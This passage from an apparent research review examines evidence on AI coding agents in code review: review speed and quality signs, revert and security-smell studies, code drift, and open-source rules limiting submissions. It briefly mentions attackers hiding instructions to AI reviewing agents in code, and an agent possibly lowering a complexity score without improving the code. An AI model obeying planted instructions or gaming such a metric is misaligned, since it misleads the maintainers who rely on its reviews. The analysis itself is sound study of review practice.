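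Dividing by size can make review look faster than it is. A two-day decision on a 500-line change counts as four days per thousand lines. If changes double in size and decisions still take two days, the measure halves, although nobody waits less. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. But size probably does not explain all of the improvement. In those groups, reviews that an agent started, or in which several agents took part, were also less likely to last more than two days, a measure that does not divide by size.

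For quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", which are signs that a review process may be weak:

| Sign | Rule |
|---|---|
| Slow review | More than two days to a decision |
| Repeated reviewer | The same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large change | More than 500 lines |
| Back-and-forth | More than three rounds of requested changes |
| Missing context | No description, or no link to the related issue |
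| No review | Nobody other than the author, human or AI, takes part |

The share of pull requests with at least one of these signs did not fall significantly in any group of projects. In the projects that adopted language-model reviewers early, the share rose from 83.6% to 88.0%. In the most recent period, 71% to 75% of pull requests with only human reviewers had such a sign, compared with 78% to 86% of those in which agents took part.

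This supports the finding that review became faster without becoming better, but only in a narrow sense of "better". Most of the difference came from repeated reviewers, and a tool that automatically reviews every pull request always counts as a repeated reviewer, however many faults it finds. Repeated reviewers are still a reasonable concern, because one reviewer's blind spots affect everything it checks. But none of the six signs measures how many faults reviewers caught or missed, so the study can't show whether detection rose or fell.

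In 75% to 95% of the review discussions that an agent started or several agents joined, the agents summarised the change and a person then replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. This person approved the fix without having seen the bug, so although a good summary can save a reviewer time, they were relying on the agent's account.

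### The case for ending mandatory human review

Some researchers think that projects should stop requiring human review. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents can now do everything human review is for: finding faults, enforcing style, spreading knowledge of the code and keeping a team aware of changes. He presents no new experiment and relies on earlier research about what agents can do and what human review costs.

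Monperrus also argues that having agents write code and people approve it combines the disadvantages of both. Agents' code can look correct but contain errors that are hard to see in a diff. Reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides little assurance. The review queue also grows as agents get faster, and developers at large companies already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He proposes having an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the risk exceeds a set limit.

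According to the company's records, reviewers did not keep up with a 3.1-fold increase in volume. Substantive reviews remained slow, and the company coped by letting more work bypass reviewers. A project that expects similar growth can't keep its old level of human review unless it adds reviewers or limits submissions.

His claim that human approval gives no real assurance goes further than the evidence. Silent approvals became a larger share of human review at the company, but people also left more comments on AI-labelled work than on comparable changes. Nachuma and Zibran found that agents changed their code in response to some reviewers' specific objections. In the planted-flaw experiments, reviewers found between 3% and 68% of security flaws, depending on the flaw and the instructions. Human review is therefore unreliable, but removing it would let more flaws through unless an agent caught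 the same ones.

Monperrus has little direct evidence on the most important question, which is whether agents catch problems in review. He cites research in which AI comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers on a significant part of a test set. He also notes that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. But agents in SWE-bench receive a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has described.

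At He's company, AI reviews reached 84% of pull requests and the revert rate stayed flat, but people still reviewed 68%, so the results don't test his proposal by showing what happens when people stop reviewing. The lower merge rate in Chowdhury and colleagues' data doesn't refute the proposal, because it doesn't measure whether reviewers catch flaws. None of these records includes a comparison like Anthropic's, in which people and a classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Researchers could run a similar comparison for code review by planting the same flaws in changes sent to people, to agents and to both, then counting what each group caught and how often it objected to harmless code.

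Monperrus addresses several objections. An agent may approve a faulty change without expressing any doubt, so he recommends using several independent agents and training them to admit uncertainty. Shared mistakes would limit how much the extra agents help, as in the earlier calculations on correlated errors. He also accepts that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defence exists. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated reviewers, which caught 85% to 91% of deliberately harmful changes.

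Monperrus replies that reviewing individual pull requests was never a good way to protect a system's overall design. He prefers design documents and separate architecture reviews. This is a strong reply to the concern about drift, but a team that drops human review has to do those other reviews, which will take some of the time it saves.

Monperrus is less convincing on shared knowledge. Agents can write explanations of every change, but developers still have to read them. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversations and would need mentoring or working in pairs to replace them. None of the records above measures what developers know about their code, so a loss of shared knowledge could go unnoticed until something breaks and nobody understands why.

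The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests, since Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer. The disagreement is mainly about routine changes and how to identify them. Asking the reviewing agent to flag doubtful changes works only if it is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. If it confidently approves a faulty change, the change is not flagged for a person. Reviewing a random sample of agent-approved changes would give people a chance to find such errors and estimate how often they occur.

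## Repository records of what passes review and accumulates

Some effects of a merged change take months to appear, so researchers link review records to what later happened to the same code, such as bug fixes, reverts and growing complexity.

### Review and later defects before coding agents

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) compared components of three open-source projects. For each component, it measured review coverage, review participation and the number of defects found after a release. Participation is low when reviewers approve changes quickly or without discussion. After controlling for factors such as component size and earlier defects, the paper estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low participation with up to five.

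The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz et al., 2020) reanalysed the data from one of the projects, Qt, and added data from Google Chrome. The apparent influence of review changed with the choice of variables, and models without any review measures fitted the data at least as well. Changes with no discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, so those earlier defects could explain much of the link between thin review and later defects. Thin review is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a project can't use these records to estimate how many defects better review would prevent.

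*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft most often said they reviewed code to find defects. Yet only 14% of the 570 review comments classified in the study concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most changes may have had no defects, so the 14% figure doesn't show that reviewers missed many. But if a heavy load leads reviewers to comment less, a project may lose suggestions about readability and structure before it loses much defect detection, and revert rates would not reveal that loss.

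### Reverts after agents' changes

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison of later outcomes. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, with 33,596 by agents, from the AIDev dataset, and 4,027 by people. For each merged pull request, Kraishan found the file it had changed most and searched the next 90 days of that file's history for a commit (a saved change) whose message mentioned a revert. The count for people below was calculated by subtraction.

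| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Revert found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Codex's rate was about half the human rate, while Devin's was about a quarter higher.

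These percentages probably overstate how often developers undid the pull requests. Kraishan describes no check that the revert applied to that pull request, so it could have undone somebody else's change to the same file. A pull request that touches a frequently edited file would then be more likely to count as reverted, regardless of its quality. The search also misses faulty code that developers rewrote without calling the change a revert.

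The five agents have a combined rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but this result depends on Codex. Without Codex, the combined rate is about 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

### Security smells, later changes and review delays

Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code or a database command assembled from pieces of text. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63. The difference arose mainly because agents less often included passwords or similar secrets (0.9% compared with 2.2%) or code that runs arbitrary text as a program (0.2% compared with 0.8%).

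Pattern matching can find an exposed password but not a missing permission check, and some matches are harmless. The result is good evidence that agents avoided a few well-known mistakes in this period, but much weaker evidence that their code was safer overall.

Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the medians for people and the other agents ranged from 52 to 96, so each one contained more code that could match a smell. Projects had also left at least 185 of the 456 Claude Code pull requests that Kraishan retrieved unmerged, but had merged nearly all of the human ones. The 9.5% therefore partly describes unmerged code.

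Pull request size also affects the measure of later maintenance, which is the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But two or three follow-up commits would give about 0.5 for a 495-line change and about 5 for a 52-line change. Kraishan found only a negligible difference in follow-up commits between Claude Code and people before dividing by size.

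Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the median wait for the first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code and one to four hours for the other agents. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. Review records covered only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's. There were no review records for pull requests written by people, so the data can't show whether agents' work waits longer than human work.

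### How the choice of tasks limits the comparison

Developers chose which agent to use and which tasks to give it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may use Codex more often for well-defined or less complex tasks, and Copilot and Claude Code for more complicated ones. If so, Codex's changes would need fewer reverts even if all the agents were equally capable.

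The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different projects. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also active, and limited how many each repository could contribute. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. Kraishan followed 17,756 merged Codex pull requests, so at least 8,006 of those came from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison.

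One repository could have a large influence on the Codex figure. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that mochilang/mochi supplied 8,913 of the same 33,596 agent pull requests. Codex probably wrote most of these, because no other agent opened even 5,000 in the whole dataset. The project's pull requests could make up as much as half of the Codex merges that Kraishan followed. If so, the 6.1% would largely reflect how one project works.

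Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent is now a measurable engineering decision, but the data don't support choosing one product over another, because differences in tasks and projects could account for the gaps between agents. More important for review gates, agents' merged changes in popular projects did not lead to a wave of reverts within 90 days. This agrees with the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output.

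### How reviewers treated security work

Siddiq and colleagues asked whether reviewers are more careful when an agent's change concerns security. They searched the titles and descriptions of the 33,596 pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was security. They also identified 634 security-related pull requests that people had submitted to some of the same repositories.

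| | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Agents: median time to close | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours |
| People: share merged | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| People: median time to close | 7.00 hours | 4.41 hours |

Agents' security-related pull requests also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0. The gap in merge rates between security work and other work was 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as extra scrutiny of agents that handle security.

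Most of the agents' gap disappears after adjusting for size, which the study measured by description length. Projects merged security work slightly more often than other work when descriptions were up to 69 words long. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53.4% of security work and 60.2% of the rest. Three-quarters of the security pull requests had these longer descriptions. If the non-security pull requests had had the same mix of lengths, projects would have merged about 66% of them, and the gap would have been about 4.6 points. That is close to the human gap, though the human figures aren't adjusted for length.

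The difference in waiting times has a similar problem. Codex's ordinary pull requests closed in a median of about one minute, and Codex opened 65% of all the agents' pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones. Comparing pull requests from the same agent gives a better idea of what reviewers did. Devin's median was 7.7 hours for other work and 23.8 for security work, and Copilot's was 12.9 and 18.3. Reviewers seem to take longer over security changes, but the increase is proportionally much smaller than the one from 0.11 to 3.92 hours.

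Even if reviewers do take extra care, they may be taking it with the wrong changes. The study identified security work from the pull request's title and description. If an agent added a page without a check on who may open it, the pull request would probably appear in the "other" group, where reviewers moved faster. So would a malicious change described as routine. Neither the merge rate nor the waiting time measures how many flaws reviewers caught in either group.

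### Duplicate functions in crewAI

All these records concern individual changes. Detecting drift requires a comparison between each change and the rest of the code.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 617 pull requests in crewAI, an open-source Python project. The study looked for functions that do the same job as an existing function but are worded differently, which ordinary duplicate detectors tend to miss. A language model converted each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for functions with similar purposes. For each new function in a pull request, excluding those that were only moved or renamed, the researchers found the most similar function already in the project. The pull request's redundancy score was the highest of these similarities.

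The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of about 1.9. The score measures similarity, not the percentage of code that was duplicated. The two groups differed little on simpler measures. In a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents and people added nearly the same number of lines on average, but people removed more (25.5 compared with 16.6).

The gap in redundancy may partly come from the method. Because the score takes the highest similarity, a pull request with ten new functions has more chances of a close match than one with a single new function. Huang and colleagues don't report any human check of whether the closest matches were real duplicates, and they studied only one project. Still, the result fits the earlier example of the duplicated date functions.

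Huang and colleagues used a second model to label the emotion in human reviewers' comments on the larger set. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, and less often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible code hides redundancy from reviewers, so the extra maintenance work builds up unnoticed.

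The comments are poor evidence for that conclusion. A reviewer can point out a duplicate politely, and may have no reason to be angry with a machine. Many human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an agent, and these would probably count as neutral. A direct test would count how often reviewers mentioned duplicates in pull requests confirmed to contain them.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers referred to existing code outside the diff more often in larger repositories, where there is more for an author to overlook. This was true of both human-written and agent-written changes, with only weak evidence that the increase was steeper for agents. If agents miss more existing code than people do, reviewers don't seem to be correcting them much more often. But over half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened under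 their own account, and that developer may have already accounted for code the agent had not seen.

### Lasting complexity after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured deterioration across whole projects. The study used configuration files to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such files. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same months. This gives the effect of Cursor if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, and their trends before adoption were consistent with that.

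Each month from January 2024 to August 2025, the researchers ran SonarQube, a tool that analyses code without running it. Its complexity measure estimates how hard the code is to follow, and its warnings cover possible bugs, security problems and maintenance issues.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
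| Warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

In the first month after adoption, projects added several times as many lines as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The rise in warnings and complexity persisted through all six months that the researchers plotted.

In a second model, which follows how output and code size affect each other over time, much of the deterioration appears to come from having more code. At the same code size and pace of output, Cursor was associated with about 9% more complexity and no clear change in warnings. The distinction matters less to maintainers, who have to look after all of the code.

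The lack of a clear rise in duplication is consistent with the crewAI result. SonarQube usually counts a passage as duplicated only if it shares at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens (the small units that make up code) with another passage, so forty date functions with different wording could all go uncounted.

Greater complexity also appeared to slow later work. He and colleagues report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added the following month by 64.5%, but their coefficient, −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, implies a cut of about 39%. By the same calculation, the average adopter's 41.6% increase in complexity would cut later output by about 22%. This is too little to explain why the whole gain disappeared, as He and colleagues recognise in their own estimate. They suggest that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

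The study provides little evidence on how well review gates stop drift, because many of the projects may not have had them. The median project had three contributors and 18 pull requests in total. Companies with mandatory review might catch more of the added complexity. But developers in this study usually worked alongside the agent, whereas newer agents submit finished changes with less supervision. The study does show that complexity can build up within months and that monthly measurements can detect it.

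### Whether reviewers notice architectural erosion

A system's architecture is the plan for how its parts fit together. *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2022) distinguishes architecture erosion, in which changes break the plan, from architecture drift, in which changes add design decisions that the plan never covered. We use "drift" more broadly here, to include both. Erosion should be easier to notice because a reviewer can point to the rule that a change breaks.

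Two studies searched old review comments for such objections. In *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) examined reviews from 2014 to 2018 in Nova and Neutron, two parts of the cloud-computing platform OpenStack. They read 20,211 comments that contained relevant keywords and 1,063 random comments that did not. Of these, 502 comments from 472 discussions concerned erosion. The most common subjects included broken architectural rules, duplicated functions and circular dependencies between parts of the system.

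The paper reports that 2.4% of comments concerned erosion, but most of the comments it checked had been selected by keyword. Of the 1,063 comments chosen at random, seven concerned erosion. If that rate held for all 289,100 comments without keywords, the keyword search missed about 1,900, nearly four times as many as it found. Even with those included, less than 1% of all comments would concern erosion. The 1,900 estimate is based on only seven comments, so the real number could easily be half or double that.

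Developers usually acted when a reviewer raised such a problem. They fixed it in 312 of the 361 discussions about changes that were eventually merged, and left it in place in the other 49. The paper's higher figure, 423 of 472 problems addressed, also counts 111 abandoned changes as addressed. Most of those had failed automated tests, so the reviewer's objection may have had little to do with why they were abandoned.

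*Warnings* found a similar response in a larger set, which added two Qt projects and extended to 2020. Reviewers described a violation in 606 of the 21,583 comments that matched the keywords, and about 90% of the responses involved restructuring or removing code. The largest group of 205 comments concerned inconsistent structure, such as one component working differently from others of its kind. Only 11 comments concerned the system's architectural requirements.

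These studies show that reviewers can recognise erosion and that developers will often repair it before merging. As with other flaws, the records can't show what share of it reviewers notice. Discussions of erosion in Nova and Neutron declined over the five years. Li, Soliman and colleagues interpret this as the architecture becoming stable, but reviewers might also have become used to the flaws or stopped looking for them. The researchers suggest that reviewers seldom discuss architecture because they concentrate on the submitted code and may not know the wider system well.

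Human reviewers in established projects such as these had years to learn the design. A maintainer who receives many agents' changes may have less time to use that knowledge. Agents can also make structural choices that nobody explicitly approves. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier work in which different wording of the same task led agents to build structurally different systems. A reviewer who sees only one of these versions may not realise that the structure could have been different.

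### Why reverts miss drift

Developers revert a change when they can connect it to a problem. If a repository has forty duplicate date functions, each one works, so no failure points to a particular pull request. By the time someone notices the duplication, other code depends on each copy, and reverting the original pull requests would break that code. The practical fix is a new change that moves all of it to one function, which would appear in the project's history as ordinary refactoring.

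Kraishan followed each change for 90 days, but duplication causes problems when the shared logic has to change, which could be a year later. A developer might then correct some copies and overlook others. The project would record the resulting bug and its fix without linking them to the pull request that introduced the extra copy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such inconsistent updates were a major source of defects.

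Measures of later activity can even make drift look like good quality. If an agent puts a duplicate in a new file, the file may have no follow-up commits or reverts, either because the code was right the first time or because everyone forgot about the file.

### Checks on the whole system

Different checks on the accumulated code cover different kinds of deterioration:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
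|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | Long copied passages | Functions that do the same job in different words |
| Similarity between functions | Likely duplicates with different wording | Duplicated work spread over several functions |
| Total complexity | Growth in code that is hard to follow | Whether useful features justify the growth |
| Dependencies between parts | Circular links and forbidden connections | Poor choices that no rule covers |
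| Periodic audit by someone who knows the design | Inconsistent or unnecessary structure | Problems outside the part examined |

To check dependencies, the team must first write down which parts of the system may use which others. A tool then compares the code with those rules. *Towards Automated Identification of Violation Symptoms of Architecture Erosion* (2023) calls this conformance checking the most common way to detect architectural violations. Li, Soliman and colleagues also note that existing tools can't identify some structural problems, such as an interface whose purpose is unclear, so an audit is still needed.

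Reasonable evidence suggests that automated measures can detect drift. The Cursor study used a free edition of SonarQube to track more than 2,000 projects and found a clear rise in complexity. But the study had similar projects for comparison, while a single team sees only its own total, which also rises when it adds useful features. Tracking complexity relative to the amount of code would help separate drift from added features, though a project can become harder to maintain simply by growing.

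Evidence that these checks reduce drift is much weaker. He et al. suggest pausing for clean-up when quality measures cross a limit, and requiring more tests as the code grows. Li, Soliman et al. suggest measuring symptoms of erosion in each part of a system and restructuring any part that exceeds a set threshold. Neither team tested its proposal. The OpenStack records are somewhat encouraging, because developers fixed most of the problems that reviewers named. But those reviewers could hold up a change until its author fixed it. An audit finds problems after the merge, when the author may have moved on and clean-up competes with new features.

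An automated reviewer told to check code structure might catch some problems earlier. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* varied the instructions to a coding agent and measured the structure of the resulting code. The instructions changed the structure under one of the two architectures compared, while an AI reviewer that considered cohesion, meaning whether related code stays together, changed it under both. This suggests that review can influence structure where instructions to the coding agent can't, but a different structure is not necessarily easier to maintain.

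Researchers could test whole-system checks the way He and colleagues studied Cursor, by comparing projects that introduce a complexity limit or regular audits with similar projects that don't. They could also run a controlled experiment with SlopCodeBench, a benchmark cited in the paper on AI reviewers, which measures how agents degrade a codebase over a long series of changes. Some runs would have a reviewer who sees only each diff, and others would have a regular check of the whole system followed by clean-up. Researchers would need to judge the result by how easily developers could make later changes, because an agent might learn to lower a complexity score without making the code easier to work with.

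## Evidence on rules that make submitting harder

Besides checking the whole system for harm that has already got in, a project can also try to reduce the number of changes that reach its reviewers by making submitting harder. Most rules of this kind don't examine the code, so they help only if they discourage bad submissions more than good ones, or if reviewers use the time saved to review the remaining submissions more carefully.

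### How effort worked as a filter

When open-source projects ran on mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs and format a patch correctly. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) argues that most people who did this had engaged with the project, though it didn't guarantee good code. These requirements also kept many people out, so projects spent years making it easier to contribute, for example by labelling easy tasks for newcomers.

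Agents can make it worthwhile to submit changes that are unlikely to be merged. As a rough example, suppose a contributor values a merged change as much as ten hours of their time. If the change takes five hours to write by hand, it is worth submitting only if it has at least a 50% chance of being merged. If an agent cuts the work to three minutes, a 0.5% chance is enough. The reviewer's work is the same in both cases. Rules that make submitting harder increase the contributor's effort again, so that changes with little chance of being merged are no longer worth submitting.

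A long form, though, might take a person twenty minutes and an agent a few seconds, so it would discourage careful people more than automated accounts. A rule is more likely to work if it requires something an agent can't easily get, such as one of a limited number of slots or a maintainer's personal trust.

Some evidence suggests that the old filter has weakened. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 million pull requests in 294 popular repositories and compared 2025 with a prediction based on figures from 2023 and 2024. Contributors opened 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, and the merge rate was about 1% lower. Among people who submitted only once to a repository, the merge rate was 18% lower, a fall from roughly 50% to 40% by the study's figures.

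The study had no comparison group, so the effects of other changes in 2025 could be mistaken for effects of AI. It also didn't identify which pull requests AI had written. One-time contributors supplied only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, so a rule that stopped only them would have removed little of the extra volume. The rest came from repeat contributors, who could be established contributors using agents or strangers sending a dozen changes in a day.

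### What each rule filters and whom it excludes

| Rule | What it filters | Whom it can exclude | How a submitter can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | Many submissions from one account | Productive outsiders | Use more accounts or spread across projects |
| Invitation | Strangers whom no maintainer trusts | Newcomers without contacts | Build trust first, then misuse it |
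| Disclosure of AI use | Nothing directly, but it helps reviewers sort submissions | Honest AI users, if reviewers hold it against them | Say nothing |
| Waiting period | New accounts and impulsive submissions | Newcomers with an urgent fix | Wait, or use an older account |
| Closure to outsiders | All outside code | Every outside contributor | Submit a bug report instead |

Ghostty, a terminal program, requires discussion before it accepts code. Vouch, a tool by Ghostty's creator Mitchell Hashimoto, lets people participate only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Vouching replaces some code review with judgements about people, which also take time and can be wrong.

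Waiting periods are common on Wikipedia. On the English edition, a new account usually has to be four days old and have made ten edits before its owner can change certain protected pages. The delay may deter a vandal who acts on impulse, but an agent can easily make ten trivial edits and wait four days.

Most open-source AI policies set conditions on AI use instead of banning it. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of 86 organisations by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that complete bans tend to be concentrated in low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time to spare.

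A few projects refuse outside code altogether. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request. It turns proposed fixes into issues (entries in the project's list of problems) and feature requests into discussions. The maintainers still learn what users need and can have their own agents write the code, but they have to review that code.

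A project can use its own agents and still accept outside submissions. Vercel's AI SDK project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. Four weeks after setting up a team of agents, Vercel claimed that they wrote 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests and closed 70% to 80% of issues, though closing an issue doesn't always mean solving the problem.

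A project can also remove the reward for submitting. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless AI-generated ones. By April, curl's lead developer said that such reports had stopped and that good ones were increasing, almost all made with AI help, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who only wanted money, but AI tools had also improved.

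Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt certain measures. Stricter automated tests were the most popular, with 73% likely or very likely to adopt them. The figure was 63% for required disclosure, 62% for a gate before review, such as requiring permission for a planned change, and 39% for verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member. The survey measured willingness to adopt a rule, which may depend more on how easy the rule is to introduce than on how well it works.

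### How GitHub's caps work

In June 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that limits how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository at once. Anyone at the limit must close a pull request or wait for one to be merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub announced in *Set pull request limits at the organization level* that administrators could set the limit for all of an organisation's repositories at once.

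GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that pull requests opened by a person's agents count toward that person's limit. It argues that the limit makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer sees it. The evidence is three favourable quotations from maintainers, one of whom said the limit had made the team want to review pull requests again. That could be a real benefit, but GitHub gives no figures from before and after the limit was introduced.

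The cap limits how many pull requests an account can have open at once, not how many it can submit over time. If a project with a limit of three closes bad submissions after six and a half hours, one account can send about 11 a day. If the project takes two weeks to decide, the same limit allows about six a month. The cap therefore restricts outsiders most in slow projects, even if their work is good. It also doesn't limit the number of accounts, and GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of repositories.

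### What happened at Apache DataFusion

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) is a maintainer's account of using a cap at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests over the summer and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

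By 19 October, the project had set a limit of three open pull requests, not counting drafts, for each person without write access. On 1 December, Lamb reported that the total was still rising.

This doesn't show that the cap failed, because the total might have grown faster without it. A limit of three open pull requests per account also doesn't limit the total when new accounts keep arriving, since 200 accounts can have 600 open between them. The number of open pull requests is also a poor measure of the burden on reviewers, because it can rise when maintainers take longer over each change, even if fewer arrive.

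The project made several other changes that autumn. It told agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers more readily closed pull requests whose authors ignored comments or pasted in an agent's replies. Independently of the cap, the project cut the wait for automated tests to start from more than seven hours to minutes by running them in contributors' own copies of the code.

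Lamb also started checking approved pull requests before they were merged and asking for changes much more often. One author submitted more than 1,200 lines of changes, and after several revisions the project merged 191 lines that showed the new behaviour clearly. Lamb chose this example to illustrate the benefit, so it doesn't show how often such requests help. Still, asking authors to explain or simplify their work adds work where a reviewer has already seen a problem, unlike a cap, which applies to good and bad submissions alike.

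Newcomers to DataFusion now have a harder time getting their work reviewed, even when they are under the cap. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) prioritizes people who use the software, previous contributors, changes that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb concedes that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work, but expects motivated people to find a way.

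With one project and no comparison, nobody can separate the cap's effect from the effects of other changes. Many repositories have adopted caps at different times, so researchers could use GitHub's records to run a much better test, modelled on the Cursor study by He and colleagues.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Knowing what maintainers want to keep out helps in judging whether a rule filters the right submissions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" (low-quality AI-generated work) or a similar term in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

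| Outcome or feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed without merging | 97.9% |
| Merged | 0.6% |
| Still open | 1.5% |
| Linked to an existing issue | 66.6% |
| Disclosed AI use when submitted | 13.9% |
| Disclosed AI use after a maintainer asked | 1.6% |
| Author protested | 4.1% |

Most of these pull requests were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so a size limit would have stopped few of them. GitHub has considered letting projects require a linked issue, but two-thirds of the pull requests already had one. A disclosure rule would also have missed most of them unless it led more authors to disclose. But the 13.9% figure comes from projects with different rules, so it doesn't measure how many people obey a disclosure requirement.

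A cap on each author's open pull requests would not have stopped many either. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom opened only one. At Click, a Python library for command-line programs, 256 authors opened 291, so even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 35. At Transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, that limit would have stopped 156 of 454. A cap could have stopped more if some authors had other pull requests open that nobody flagged. But caps mainly address a single account that opens many pull requests, such as twelve in a night, rather than many strangers who each open one.

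Calling a pull request slop is nearly the same decision as rejecting it, so the high closure rate doesn't show that maintainers judged accurately. Maintainers would have merged a harmful change that looked fine and never labeled it slop, so the study can't measure missed harm. It also can't show how many newcomers maintainers wrongly rejected. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, and in 117 the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Few authors protested, but newcomers may leave when a maintainer closes their first contribution without explanation. Estimating wrongful rejections would require other experienced developers to judge the same changes without seeing the label or the author's name.

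The labelled pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, with about 42% from Click and Transformers. Many projects probably close such work without calling it slop, so the total is a minimum. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, but part of that rise could be due to more people using the word "slop".

### What maintainers estimate

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers suggests that the problem is much more widespread than the labels show. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI-generated work (Carter, 2026, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers there said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews.

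These figures reflect participants' impressions rather than counts. The Linux Foundation offered participants a discount on its training courses, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The figures for large projects come from only part of a small sample.

Sixty-one percent of contributors said they checked AI-assisted code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and only 5% reported little or no review. This could be consistent with the maintainers' account. If 95 careful people each submit one pull request and five careless people each submit six, the careless five submit 24% of the pull requests. Careless contributors may also be less likely to answer a survey or to admit to skipping checks.

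Ten percent of projects ban AI-assisted contributions and 35% have a policy that allows them. The rest have no policy yet, and 32% of all projects don't plan one. Of the existing policies, 76% require disclosure, yet about one contributor in five never mentions using AI, according to Help Net Security. The published results don't compare the amount of slop in projects with and without such policies, so they don't show whether the policies work.

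Rules that make submitting harder also undo some of the benefits of AI. Seventy-one percent of maintainers said AI lowers the barrier to contributing, and the same share of contributors said they were more willing to work on unfamiliar projects. Some of these contributors could become valuable to those projects, although 46% of maintainers said newcomers now need more mentoring.

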